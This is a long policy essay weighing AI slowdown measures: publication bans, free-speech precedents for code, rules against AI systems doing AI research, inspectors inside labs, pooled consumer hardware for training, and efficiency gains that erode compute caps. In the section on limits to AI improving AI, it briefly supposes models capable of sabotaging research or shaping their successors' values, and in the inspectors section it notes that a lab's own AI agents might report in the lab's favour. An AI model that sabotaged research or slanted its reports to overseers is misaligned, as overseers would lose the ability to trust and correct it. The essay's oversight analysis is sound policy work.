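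Nobody can copy a new method until someone explains or leaks it, which is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips. But a ban on publication alone would change little at the leading companies, which have already stopped publishing most of what they know. Fist and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training data in detail in 2020, and that Google published detailed research in 2022 on how compute and data affect a model's performance. They consider current disclosure minimal and want companies to publish more. A ban would mostly keep new methods from outsiders, which could slow the spread of AI but would not stop the companies from using those methods in their next runs.

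The AI Futures Project, which supports a slowdown, suggests requiring frontier companies to spend a share of their compute, perhaps 25%, on safety research and to publish the results and nearly all the code. A company that secretly used this compute to make its models more capable would pay for all the work but have to share the benefits with its competitors. Publication would therefore discourage cheating, and auditors wouldn't have to decide which experiments were really about safety.

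The AI Futures Project worries that companies might keep their best methods out of the published experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant to their real models. It would therefore start with about 5% of compute and allow exceptions for code that reveals a model's design. Whatever companies did publish would also reach people outside any agreement, which is what Scher and colleagues worry about. The two groups disagree partly because the AI Futures Project is thinking here about a few companies over the next few years, whereas Scher and colleagues want their agreement to hold for decades if necessary.

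### Source code as speech

In the United States, a ban on publishing training code would also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The nearest precedents concern encryption. In the early 1990s, the US government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it, and posting it on the internet could count as export.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had invented, together with its source code (the form of a program that people write and read). The State Department said he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. In May 1999 an appeals panel ruled two to one that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas, and that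 the rules let officials refuse a licence without clear standards or prompt court review. But it didn't decide that all software is protected speech.

*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than people often assume, because the appeals court withdrew the panel's decision later in 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the case ended without a final ruling on the question. But in *Junger v. Daley* in 2000, a different appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code.

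Courts can still uphold some restrictions on code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a 2001 case about a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, an appeals court accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it online. The court reasoned that the order targeted what the program does when run, not the ideas it expresses. A government that restricted training code would probably make the same argument. It would have to show that the restriction served an important purpose and didn't limit much more speech than necessary. That would be hard to show if the leading companies already had the code.

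The encryption rules also had a practical weakness in that they didn't apply to printed books, so the makers of the encryption program PGP published its source code on paper. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program in 1997. An important new training method could be much easier to pass on, since an expert might need only a few pages of explanation.

None of these cases gives anyone a right to carry out a training run. A court could protect the publication of a training program and still uphold a law against running it on 100,000 chips, just as the right to publish an architect's drawings doesn't include the right to put up the building.

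### Limits on AI systems that improve AI

Other proposals apply only to the companies that do frontier research. These companies already use their AI models to help develop new ones, and if models came to do most of the work, progress could become too fast for people to supervise. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would therefore bar AI systems from a major role in AI research. AI systems could still fix typos or write trivial functions, but a model could not train itself.

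It is hard to say where a trivial script ends and AI research begins. Suppose a researcher wants to find the best learning rate, a setting that controls how much each training step changes the parameters. She could ask a model to:

- correct an error in her script
- write the script, which trains a small model at 20 different rates and compares the results
- decide which rates to try next
- repeat the search overnight and use the best rate in a larger run

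The script might be only 30 lines long, and any competent programmer could write it in half an hour, but it is also an experiment in how to make AI better. One such script hardly matters, but a researcher who gets hundreds of them a week can do much more research than before. If the rule allowed every trivial script, a company could automate most of its research in small pieces. A rule strict enough to prevent that might also ban the coding assistants that its staff use all day.

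A critic of *A Narrow Path* argued that the restriction would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to be useful. *A Narrow Path* replied that the restriction covers only "found systems", meaning AI systems that developers create through mathematical optimisation, and not code that people write themselves. This makes it clearer which tools the rule covers. A researcher could freely use a hand-written program that searches for the best learning rate, but a language model would be a found system. The definition doesn't settle how much the language model could contribute, so someone would still have to decide what counts as a major part.

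The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, a nine-month-old model would have used about 30% as much compute as the newest one. The rule would also delay the point at which models used for research were capable enough to sabotage it or influence the values of their successors. The public would probably be able to use each model before it could help design the next one.

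An auditor can easily check a model's age, but would still have to look at what newer models were doing and decide whether that work counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this "seems doable with some iteration". It would like to allow newer models to do safety research, testing and monitoring, but would drop these exceptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to exploit.

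Neither restriction would stop a large training run, because people could design one with help from older models. How much the restrictions slowed progress would depend on how much automation speeds up research. The AI Futures Project considers this dependence an advantage, because people who doubt that automated research will be very fast have less reason to object to limiting it.

Congress is considering milder rules. Fist and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026 that would make developers report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models they use only internally. Developers would also have to explain publicly how they decide whether to use a new model internally, and send the Department of Commerce confidential assessments of the risks. A second bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require a report if an internal model showed,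 without prompting, that it could substantially speed up AI research. The government would learn more about automated research under these bills, but companies could continue it.

Research on software would matter even if governments limited hardware. *Keep The Future Human*, which favours compute caps, expects companies to respond by making smaller systems better and more specialised. It sees this as a benefit, because the industry could keep growing without superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would probably see these improvements as a danger.

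### Inspectors inside the labs

Rules on research are difficult to enforce from outside a company, so several proposals involve sending people in. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose that the United States and China admit each other's inspectors to their leading AI companies. Both work at the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. The inspectors could visit offices and data centres, question employees, and read the company's code, internal messages, work logs and records of chip use, but they couldn't change anything. Choussat and Khoja say this needs no new technology, because most AI companies already record employees' screens and log the computing jobs they run.

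Inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most compute and find out what they are for, rather than judge every script. They could also limit how long AI agents work without supervision, monitor how much compute the company uses to run its own models internally, and stop agents from starting training runs. An inspector can measure hours and compute without deciding whether 30 lines of code count as research. This seems a more practical way to limit automated research than defining triviality, though a company could still do a lot of research through many short, supervised jobs.

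A ban on large training runs would be fairly easy to enforce at a company with inspectors inside it. A run that uses 100,000 chips for a month shows up in the company's job records and electricity use, and many employees know about it. Choussat and Khoja compare hiding one to taking off from a runway without air traffic control noticing. Smaller violations would be harder to find. Choussat and Khoja want inspectors to approve post-training for some purposes, such as medicine or resistance to misuse, and block it for others. But training a model to do better at one task can also improve it at others, so inspectors would have to test the trained models as well as read the training plans.

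Inspectors would also have far too much material to read themselves. Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors use the company's own AI agents, or trusted outside ones, to search for possible violations. The company's own agents seem a poor choice, since the company may have influenced what they report. Outside agents would be safer, but the company would have to let them read its most valuable secrets.

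The AI Futures Project would have auditors check how companies divide their compute. One version would require at least 70% for serving outside customers and 25% for the published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. At Colossus 2, that 5% would equal about 75,000 H100s. On the earlier assumptions, these would need more than four years for a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP, compared with 77 days for the whole site. A run of 10^26 FLOP would still take only about 39 days. So the rule could make the largest runs impractical while allowing smaller ones, much as a compute cap would.

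Companies would look for ways around these shares. An outside customer might use its allowance to generate training data and sell it back to the company, so the AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' activity. It thinks employee interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to catch violations if the penalties were severe enough, though it would prefer auditors with the same access as senior staff. It also notes that even if a company had to use all its compute for customers, people could keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently.

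The most obvious objection to admitting foreign inspectors is that they could learn trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that rivals can get these secrets anyway, because employees often change companies, share breakthroughs on internal chat systems, and may be vulnerable to bribery or blackmail. They have a point about well-funded governments, but an American company would probably see a large difference between a risk of theft and a legal duty to show its code to Chinese officials, and a Chinese company would probably feel the same about American officials. Companies would resist domestic auditors less, but those auditors couldn't reassure the other country.

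Inspectors can also watch only the companies and data centres they know about. To find hidden projects, Choussat and Khoja would rely on much the same sales records, satellite images and electricity data as the plans for controlling AI chips.

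## Whether ordinary computers could be pooled to train a frontier model

Chip registers and inspectors only work if training happens on machines that a government can find. If people could train a frontier model by combining enough laptops, phones and gaming cards over the internet, governments could not stop them even by tracking every AI chip. Several groups already do decentralised training over the internet, but their largest runs have used about a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute and have run mostly on data-centre chips.

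### Why home computers are hard to combine

The simplest way to share the work is to give every machine a copy of the model and different data. After each training step, the machines average their adjustments to keep the copies identical, so each machine sends and receives a number for every parameter. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long this would take for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 on a typical home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. One exchange would take about eight days. Training needs about 235,000 exchanges, so the run would last about 5,000 years even if the computation took no time.

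Links in a data centre carry hundreds of gigabytes per second within a server and tens of gigabytes per second between servers, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. The home connection uploads 0.0075 gigabytes per second, thousands of times slower than the links between servers. Pluralis, a company that develops decentralised training, puts the gap at 100 to 1,000 times in *Decentralized Training Looms*, which is about right for volunteers with fast fibre connections. Messages also take tens or hundreds of milliseconds to arrive over home connections, compared with a few microseconds in a data centre.

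Memory is a separate problem. Training the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example takes about 16 terabytes of memory, as much as 1,000 typical laptops have. Laptops that each held part of the model would have to exchange intermediate results during every training step. If the model had 100 layers, each layer would take up about 160 gigabytes, so ten laptops would have to share it. Developers normally split a layer only among chips in the same server, because sharing a layer requires the fastest links.

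Home computers also drop out constantly, and in ordinary training, one missing machine can stop all the others. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. That is about one every three hours, even though it amounts to only one failure per chip about every six years. People close their laptops every day, and if 170 million laptops each dropped out once a day, about 2,000 would leave every second.

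### What low-communication methods gain and lose

The best-known way to reduce the traffic is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Each participant starts with the same copy of the model, trains it alone for many steps, and then calculates how much its parameters have changed. The participants average these changes, use the result to update the shared model, and start the next round from the new version. The researchers found that participants could train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality, so they needed to communicate only one five-hundredth as often.

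Participants can also shrink each message by sending only the largest changes, rounding them to a few bits, and saving what they left out for a later round. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) combined these methods to make messages 146 times smaller. With the same compression, a home computer could upload its changes to a trillion-parameter model in about an hour. Slow links are therefore a much smaller obstacle than the 5,000-year figure suggests, but every participant in DiLoCo still needs enough memory for the whole model.

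DiLoCo also wastes computation. The copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, and the averaged model is worse than one trained on all the data together. According to Epoch AI, going from one participant to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If this penalty kept growing at that rate, a network of 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a data centre to produce an equally good model. Nobody has tested DiLoCo with nearly that many participants, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

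Other projects split the model across machines instead. In Agora, a system built by Pluralis, each machine holds a few consecutive layers, and many machines hold the same ones. A coordinating program sends each batch of text through one machine for each group of layers and then back, choosing faster machines more often and avoiding any that have failed. Agora compresses the intermediate results about a hundredfold. Machines with the same layers average only 5% of their parameters at a time, in the background, so no machine has to wait. Splitting also adds relatively less overhead as models grow, because doubling a model's width doubles the traffic but quadruples the arithmetic.

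Part of post-training is easier to spread out. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and each machine can work on its own problems without waiting for the rest. Prime Intellect, another decentralised training company, used more than 800 machines this way for its INTELLECT-2 model. The machines that produced attempts did four times as much computing as those that updated the parameters. But INTELLECT-2 started from a finished 32-billion-parameter model, so someone had to do the main training run first.

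### The largest runs so far

The table shows the main decentralised training runs whose developers reported enough detail to estimate the compute. The FLOP figures assume 6 FLOP per parameter per token, except for Pluralis, which measured its own.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Hardware | Share of Grok 4's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s | 0.01% |
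| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | About 135 B200s at a time | 0.1% |
| Pluralis-8B (May–June 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10^22 | About 60 volunteers' machines at a time, mostly with gaming or workstation cards, plus about 44 of the company's own | 0.006% |
| Orion-100B (June 2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 48 A100s | 0.0001% |

Covenant-72B is the largest of these training runs by compute. Anyone could join, but each participant needed at least eight B200s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips more powerful than the H100. About 17 participants contributed at any one time. They trained separately for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging their changes to the model, so the chips were busy almost 95% of the time. A separate program checked whether contributions reduced the model's error, in order to catch faulty or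 dishonest ones. The finished model was roughly as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre and released in 2023.

The Pluralis-8B training run, which lasted 40 days and involved 330 machines, is the best evidence about consumer hardware. It processed 63% as many tokens per unit of rated computing power as a comparable H100 cluster. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. In smaller tests, Avraham and colleagues found that training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of machines completed each averaging round.

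But volunteers needed more powerful machines than a typical home computer. The minimum was a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory, and a download speed of 200 megabits per second. Half of the machines had more than 500 gigabytes of ordinary memory, which suggests that many were servers or rented machines. More than a fifth used the L40S, a data-centre card. Pluralis ran the first and last groups of the model's layers entirely on its own machines. The whole network did only as much work as about 22 H100s would have in the same 40 days, at the rate assumed earlier. Renting those H100s would have cost about $43,000.

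Some developers measure records by parameters instead. 0G Labs (2026) announced that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, eight months before Covenant-72B. But parameter count is a poor guide to the size of a training run. For example, Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the model's training ran for about two days, at roughly 65% of data-centre speed, before the developers stopped it to save money. They were testing whether such a large model could be split among single chips in five data centres, and plan to try consumer machines later.

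According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful decentralised run used AI chips in different places and reached about 0.1% of frontier scale. That figure is correct if Covenant-72B is compared with Grok 4, but it is too high for late 2026. The largest runs now probably use between 10^27 and 4 × 10^27 FLOP, and Covenant-72B used only 0.01% to 0.05% of that. The figure for a run mainly on consumer cards is lower, at most about 0.003%.

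The gap between decentralised and frontier runs could shrink. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the training compute of decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends held, the two would meet in about five and a half years. The largest decentralised runs had then used up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so the trend pointed to roughly 10^25 by the end of 2026. None of the 2026 runs in the table is close to that size. A single year is not much evidence of a slowdown, since one big project could restore the trend.

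### What Folding@home shows

People have pooled far more computing for other purposes. Folding@home is a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move, which helps researchers look for drugs. After the COVID-19 pandemic caused a surge of interest in 2020, its volunteers' devices together reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. Gensyn's *GPT@home* puts the number of devices at 2 million, which gives an average of about 1.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s each, close to the rate assumed for a laptop in the earlier examples.

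If a network of that size could train a model without losing efficiency, it would complete about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4. In nine months it would complete about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, around a ninth of what Grok 4 used. A sixfold efficiency loss from DiLoCo would reduce that share to about 2%.

Folding@home had almost no such losses, because its work is easy to divide. A server sends each volunteer a short piece of a simulation that fits in one computer's memory. The volunteer's computer works on it for hours or days without contacting the others, then sends back a fairly small result. If the result never arrives, the server gives the same piece to someone else. Researchers learn about a protein by combining many separate simulations, so it hardly matters when each one finishes or which computer ran it.

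Training is a long sequence of adjustments to a model's parameters, each calculated from the result of the previous ones. An adjustment calculated from an old version of the model may no longer help, so a volunteer who returned a result two days late would have wasted most of the effort. DiLoCo makes training somewhat more like Folding@home by letting copies of the model train independently for longer, but it still has to combine the copies regularly.

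Payment might attract more people than a good cause. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* reports that Salad, a company that rents out idle gaming cards, has more than 60,000 active each day. It also describes a preprint that found a cryptocurrency called Pearl using the equivalent of 320,000 RTX 3090s (gaming cards from 2020) to do random matrix arithmetic. At 10^13 FLOP/s per card, that would be slightly more computing power than Folding@home had. The cards did no useful AI work, so Pearl shows that people will connect their cards for money, but not that those cards could train a model.

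Epoch AI also considers Bitcoin, whose mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to build a data centre capable of a 3 × 10^27 FLOP training run. But Bitcoin machines can't train AI, and investors who wanted to earn money from decentralised training would presumably buy AI chips, which the proposed registers would cover. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but are unlikely to match the frontier this decade.

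### How many of the world's devices a frontier run would need

Plan A's estimate of 5% to 10% of all phones and computers is hard to check directly because Astral Codex Ten doesn't give the calculation. Any such estimate depends on the size of the training run, the time available, the speed of each device, the losses from pooling and the number of devices in the world.

The earlier estimate that 170 million laptops could complete a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP in nine months assumes that each sustains 10^12 FLOP/s and that combining them loses no performance. The number of devices in the world is harder to estimate. HotHardware's *Get Paid To Run AI* cites an estimate by FAR Labs, a company that wants to rent idle graphics processors, that there are 3 billion of them. Based on that estimate, the run would need about 6% of the world's devices, which is within Plan A's range.

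That calculation leaves out all the difficulties of pooling. If DiLoCo multiplies the necessary compute by six, and the average device is switched on, plugged in and idle for eight hours a day, the run would need 18 times as many devices. The table also includes a smaller run and a network of only gaming computers that sustain 10^13 FLOP/s each.

| Run completed in nine months | Devices with no losses | Share of 3 billion | Devices with 18-fold losses | Share of 3 billion |
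|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4), laptops | 21 million | 0.7% | 380 million | 13% |
| 4 × 10^27 FLOP, laptops | 170 million | 6% | 3 billion | 100% |
| 4 × 10^27 FLOP, gaming computers | 17 million | 0.6% | 300 million | 10% |

Counting every phone would probably at least double the 3 billion, which would halve the percentages. But the sixfold figure is based on 10,000 participants, and 170 million laptops could hold about 170,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model, so the loss could be larger. The table also leaves out the time needed to pass intermediate results between laptops that share a copy. Plan A's 5% to 10% is therefore plausible for a run of Grok 4's size with heavy losses, or for a larger run with light ones, but it probably understates the difficulty of the largest runs of late 2026.

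Nobody could enlist that many devices unnoticed. A laptop that trains a model for hours gets hot, runs its fan and uses noticeably more electricity. If 170 million devices each drew 50 watts, they would use 8.5 gigawatts, more than 20 times as much as xAI's Colossus did in early 2025. Internet providers would see the traffic, and security researchers would soon analyze the program responsible. Even 21 million devices would be ten times as many as Folding@home attracted with worldwide publicity and a popular cause.

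Governments might struggle to stop a network even if they noticed it, particularly if its members lived in many countries. But the existing systems have central points, so a government could shut them down by acting against a few organisations. Pluralis decided which machines could join its run, kept the checkpoints (saved copies of the model), and could exclude a machine by not renewing its credentials. Covenant-72B depended on the program that scored contributions and on storage from Cloudflare, an American company. Pluralis has published its code, so someone elsewhere could start again, but they would have to find new volunteers and persuade them to ignore the law.

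### Hobbyists, companies and states

Hobbyists can train a small model together. Pluralis turned away many volunteers for lack of room, but only 612 different internet addresses ever asked to join, and a frontier run would need millions of comparable machines. Hobbyists matter more if the limit on training compute is very low. MIRI's treaty would require approval for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a range that includes both Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B. A network the size of Folding@home could pass the upper limit in about a month, even if inefficiency cut its useful computing power sixfold. The possibility of pooling is therefore a weak objection to a ban on frontier runs, but a fairly strong one to a treaty that tries to stop much smaller runs.

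A company has little reason to use other people's laptops while it can buy or rent AI chips. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train* describes a Microsoft proposal to split training into small tasks for idle gaming computers whose owners agree to take part, but Microsoft hasn't announced a product. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this kind of community project from a large company training one model across several of its own data centres. Companies are much closer to training frontier models across their own data centres than on pooled personal computers.

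*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarises a test in which developers trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. They used a newer version of DiLoCo that lets the other sites continue when one fails. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that this version ran about as fast at separate sites as at a single one, whereas ordinary training became more than 10 to 20 times slower. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites. All of these sites would contain registered AI chips, so chip controls would still apply to them. But a rule limiting the size of each building would fail, and inspectors would need to count all the chips a company could connect.

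A state that openly enlisted its population's devices would get a slow and fragile system. It would do better to buy gaming cards and put them in a data centre, where it could connect them with fast cables and nobody would switch them off. If each card ran at the average speed of the machines in the Pluralis run, about 2 million could perform 4 × 10^27 FLOP in nine months. Cards like the RTX 4090 draw up to 450 watts, so 2 million would need up to 900 megawatts. A site of that size would be about as hard to hide as one full of AI chips, but a register that covered only AI chips would not record the purchase of the cards.

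## How long a hardware limit holds as training becomes more efficient

Algorithmic progress weakens a hardware limit even if everyone obeys it. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train this year may take a third or a tenth of that next year, so the same number of chips outside a government's control can do more each year. How long a limit lasts depends on how quickly algorithms improve and on how small a group of chips inspectors can still find.

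### How fast training is getting cheaper

If training efficiency triples each year, a developer using the same amount of compute as last year can get results that would have required three times as much compute last year. The term "algorithmic progress" is slightly misleading, since most estimates also count gains from better training data.

For several years, the usual estimate was that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability fell about threefold a year. This figure comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that the necessary compute had halved roughly every eight months. In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, projected that such a rate, combined with cheaper hardware, would cut the cost of training a model of a given capability about 1,000-fold in five years.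 In that case, countries without access to new chips would be only two to three years behind the frontier, provided they could still learn the new methods.

Most newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale to compare models from different years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the compute needed to match earlier models fell. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still relies on the 2024 study. In February 2026 Anson Ho, who worked on that study, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and estimated that training efficiency improves about tenfold a year.

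| Source | Central estimate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2024 study | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, December 2025 | 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on the averaging | 2 to 200 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | None given | 2 to 6 |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The ranges are wide because developers rarely disclose their training compute and because models soon reach the maximum score on most benchmarks. A single pair of models can also distort the result. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Extending that to a full year would give a rate of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold. Epoch AI adds that none of the estimates fully captures post-training, and that developers may tune their models to do well on benchmarks.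 Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but thinks it is good enough to support a rate of several-fold a year.

### What eight chips could eventually train

Eight H100s fit in one server and cost about $270,000 at the release price. At the rate assumed earlier, they would complete about 10^23 FLOP in a year, a thousandth of the 10^26 FLOP training run in the earlier example. Training methods would have to become 1,000 times more efficient for the server to produce an equally capable model in a year. That would take about 6.3 years if efficiency tripled each year, 10 years if it doubled, 3 years if it rose tenfold, and less than two years at MIRI's highest estimate. The server would have enough memory, because a run of 10^23 FLOP suits a model with about 30 billion parameters, which needs about 480 of the server's 640 gigabytes.

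This calculation is for a fixed capability. In 6.3 years the server could match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today, but a company with 100,000 H100s could use the same methods and would still have 12,500 times as much compute. Without a limit, if training compute grew fivefold a year and methods improved threefold, effective compute at the frontier would grow fifteenfold a year and reach 1,000 times its present level in about 2.6 years. If a cap kept the largest runs at their present size, the same growth would take 6.3 years.

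So a cap can slow progress at the frontier considerably without stopping today's capabilities from spreading. That may satisfy someone who mainly fears superintelligence, but it's much less useful if the worry is that current models could help people make biological weapons.

### Whether the gains depend on more compute

Some of the measured progress may have come from the growth of compute itself. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP and adding later improvements gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of that gain comes from the transformer and "Chinchilla" scaling (a 2022 finding that developers should train smaller models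 on more data), both of which help more in larger runs.

If this is right, someone with eight H100s would benefit less than the average rates suggest, and the gap in the example would take longer to close. A cap on large runs would also slow measured progress, because developers could no longer train at the scales where these methods help most. But the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so the larger figures come from extrapolating the trend by five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also thinks better data explains much of the progress, and gains from data may depend less on scale. Models improved a good deal in the year before Ho's review without much growth in training compute.

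Training consists mostly of matrix multiplication. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that the number of operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows as n^2.25, compared with n^3 for the ordinary method, but this result is very unlikely to reduce training costs soon. For matrices with 10,000 rows, n^3 is 1,000 times as large as n^2.25, but these expressions leave out a constant factor, which was so large in the previous record-holding methods that nobody uses them. Even Strassen's much simpler method from 1969 is rare in AI training, because it moves more data and loses some precision, and AI chips have circuits designed for the ordinary method.

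### Whether a cap would slow research

Researchers test new methods by training models, so a cap might also slow algorithmic progress directly. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute past innovations needed. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, listed 36 innovations used in the main training runs of Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier versions. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total compute used to train all the models in the original publication and, where the publication gave enough detail, recorded the combined speed of the hardware.

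Many of the innovations took little computation to develop. The inventors of the transformer used one machine with eight chips, and all their experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation in total, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same calculation, which researchers can check without training a whole model. Such work may still need a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, the researchers who developed ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's memory among chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

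Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could have developed under different caps. A cap at either the compute used to train GPT-2 or eight H100s would have excluded only about half of them. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the compute used to develop a typical innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware about 2.1-fold. If that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, so a cap at those levels might slow research by then.

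The method has several weaknesses, most of which Barnett points out:

- Publications rarely report failed experiments, which may have used much more compute than the successful ones.
- An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and the estimates often leave out the later tests at full scale.
- OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep many of their methods secret, so innovations that only they use are missing.
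- The list leaves out post-training, which has become much more important.

All of these except perhaps the last suggest that a cap would do more than the main result implies. But researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to economise, and could probably have made some of the same discoveries with fewer.

The count also weights every innovation equally. If the transformer and Chinchilla scaling produced most of the gains, it matters more whether a cap would have prevented those two. The transformer could easily have been developed under either cap. Google DeepMind's demonstration of Chinchilla scaling included a model trained with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, hundreds of times the compute used to train GPT-2. Smaller experiments might have suggested the same rule, but developers would have had less reason to trust it. A tight cap would therefore probably leave researchers with plenty of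 ideas but make it hard to find out which ones work in large models.

AI systems could eventually do much of this research themselves, using chips that a cap on training leaves available for inference. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. It would do so only if AI systems took over research tasks quickly enough and also produced enough additional research per chip. The second condition requires each doubling of cumulative research effort to more than double the amount of research that the same chips can do. Tadepalli's central estimate is that research per chip doubles 1.07 times for each doubling of effort, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, so the condition may or may not be met. Progress accelerated in 49% of the simulations, and uncertainty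 about the rate of efficiency gains affected the results more than everything else combined.

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, which a cap would restrict. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists ways around a compute shortage, including better predictions from small experiments and methods that need no experiments at all. Nobody knows how well these would work. But if a government capped training and let companies automate research without limit, the cap might become outdated much sooner than past rates of efficiency improvement suggest.

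### Whether the largest models keep their lead

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the advantage of very large training runs will eventually shrink anyway. They start from a formula that relates a model's average prediction error L to its training compute C:

L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

An error of 1.7 remains however much compute is used. Ten times as much compute reduces the rest of the error by about 30%, so each further tenfold increase removes less. Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer who always spends $1,000 with one whose budget starts at $1,000 and grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit equally from cheaper chips and better methods. With these figures, the difference in their models' errors peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty.

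The evidence for this is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models that are cheap to run had come much closer to the best models on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning. But when they compared models by number of parameters, a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing. They acknowledge that their formula may not apply when models learn from trial and error or from data they generate themselves, as frontier models increasingly do.

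A more serious problem is that a small difference in error can mean a large difference in ability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's own error measurements. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A model at about 0.76 began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics after an upgrade. These scores come from different data than the formula's, so we can't compare the two directly, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by only about 0.08. Pachocki expects that as models approach the lowest possible error, smaller reductions will bring larger gains in intelligence, which is nearly the opposite of what the "meek models" argument depends on. It therefore seems unwise to assume that small training runs will soon be almost as good as large ones.

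### Distillation and inference

Developers can also get around a training threshold through distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger existing model, called the teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. If regulators count only the small model's training run, it can stay far below a threshold that the teacher exceeded. They could also count the teacher's compute, but that is difficult if another company trained the teacher.

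Distillation mostly spreads capabilities instead of creating new ones, because someone has to train the teacher model first. A cap that stopped larger training runs would therefore still limit what anyone could distil. But the cap would do little to protect frontier companies' lead. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, though distillation is only one reason.

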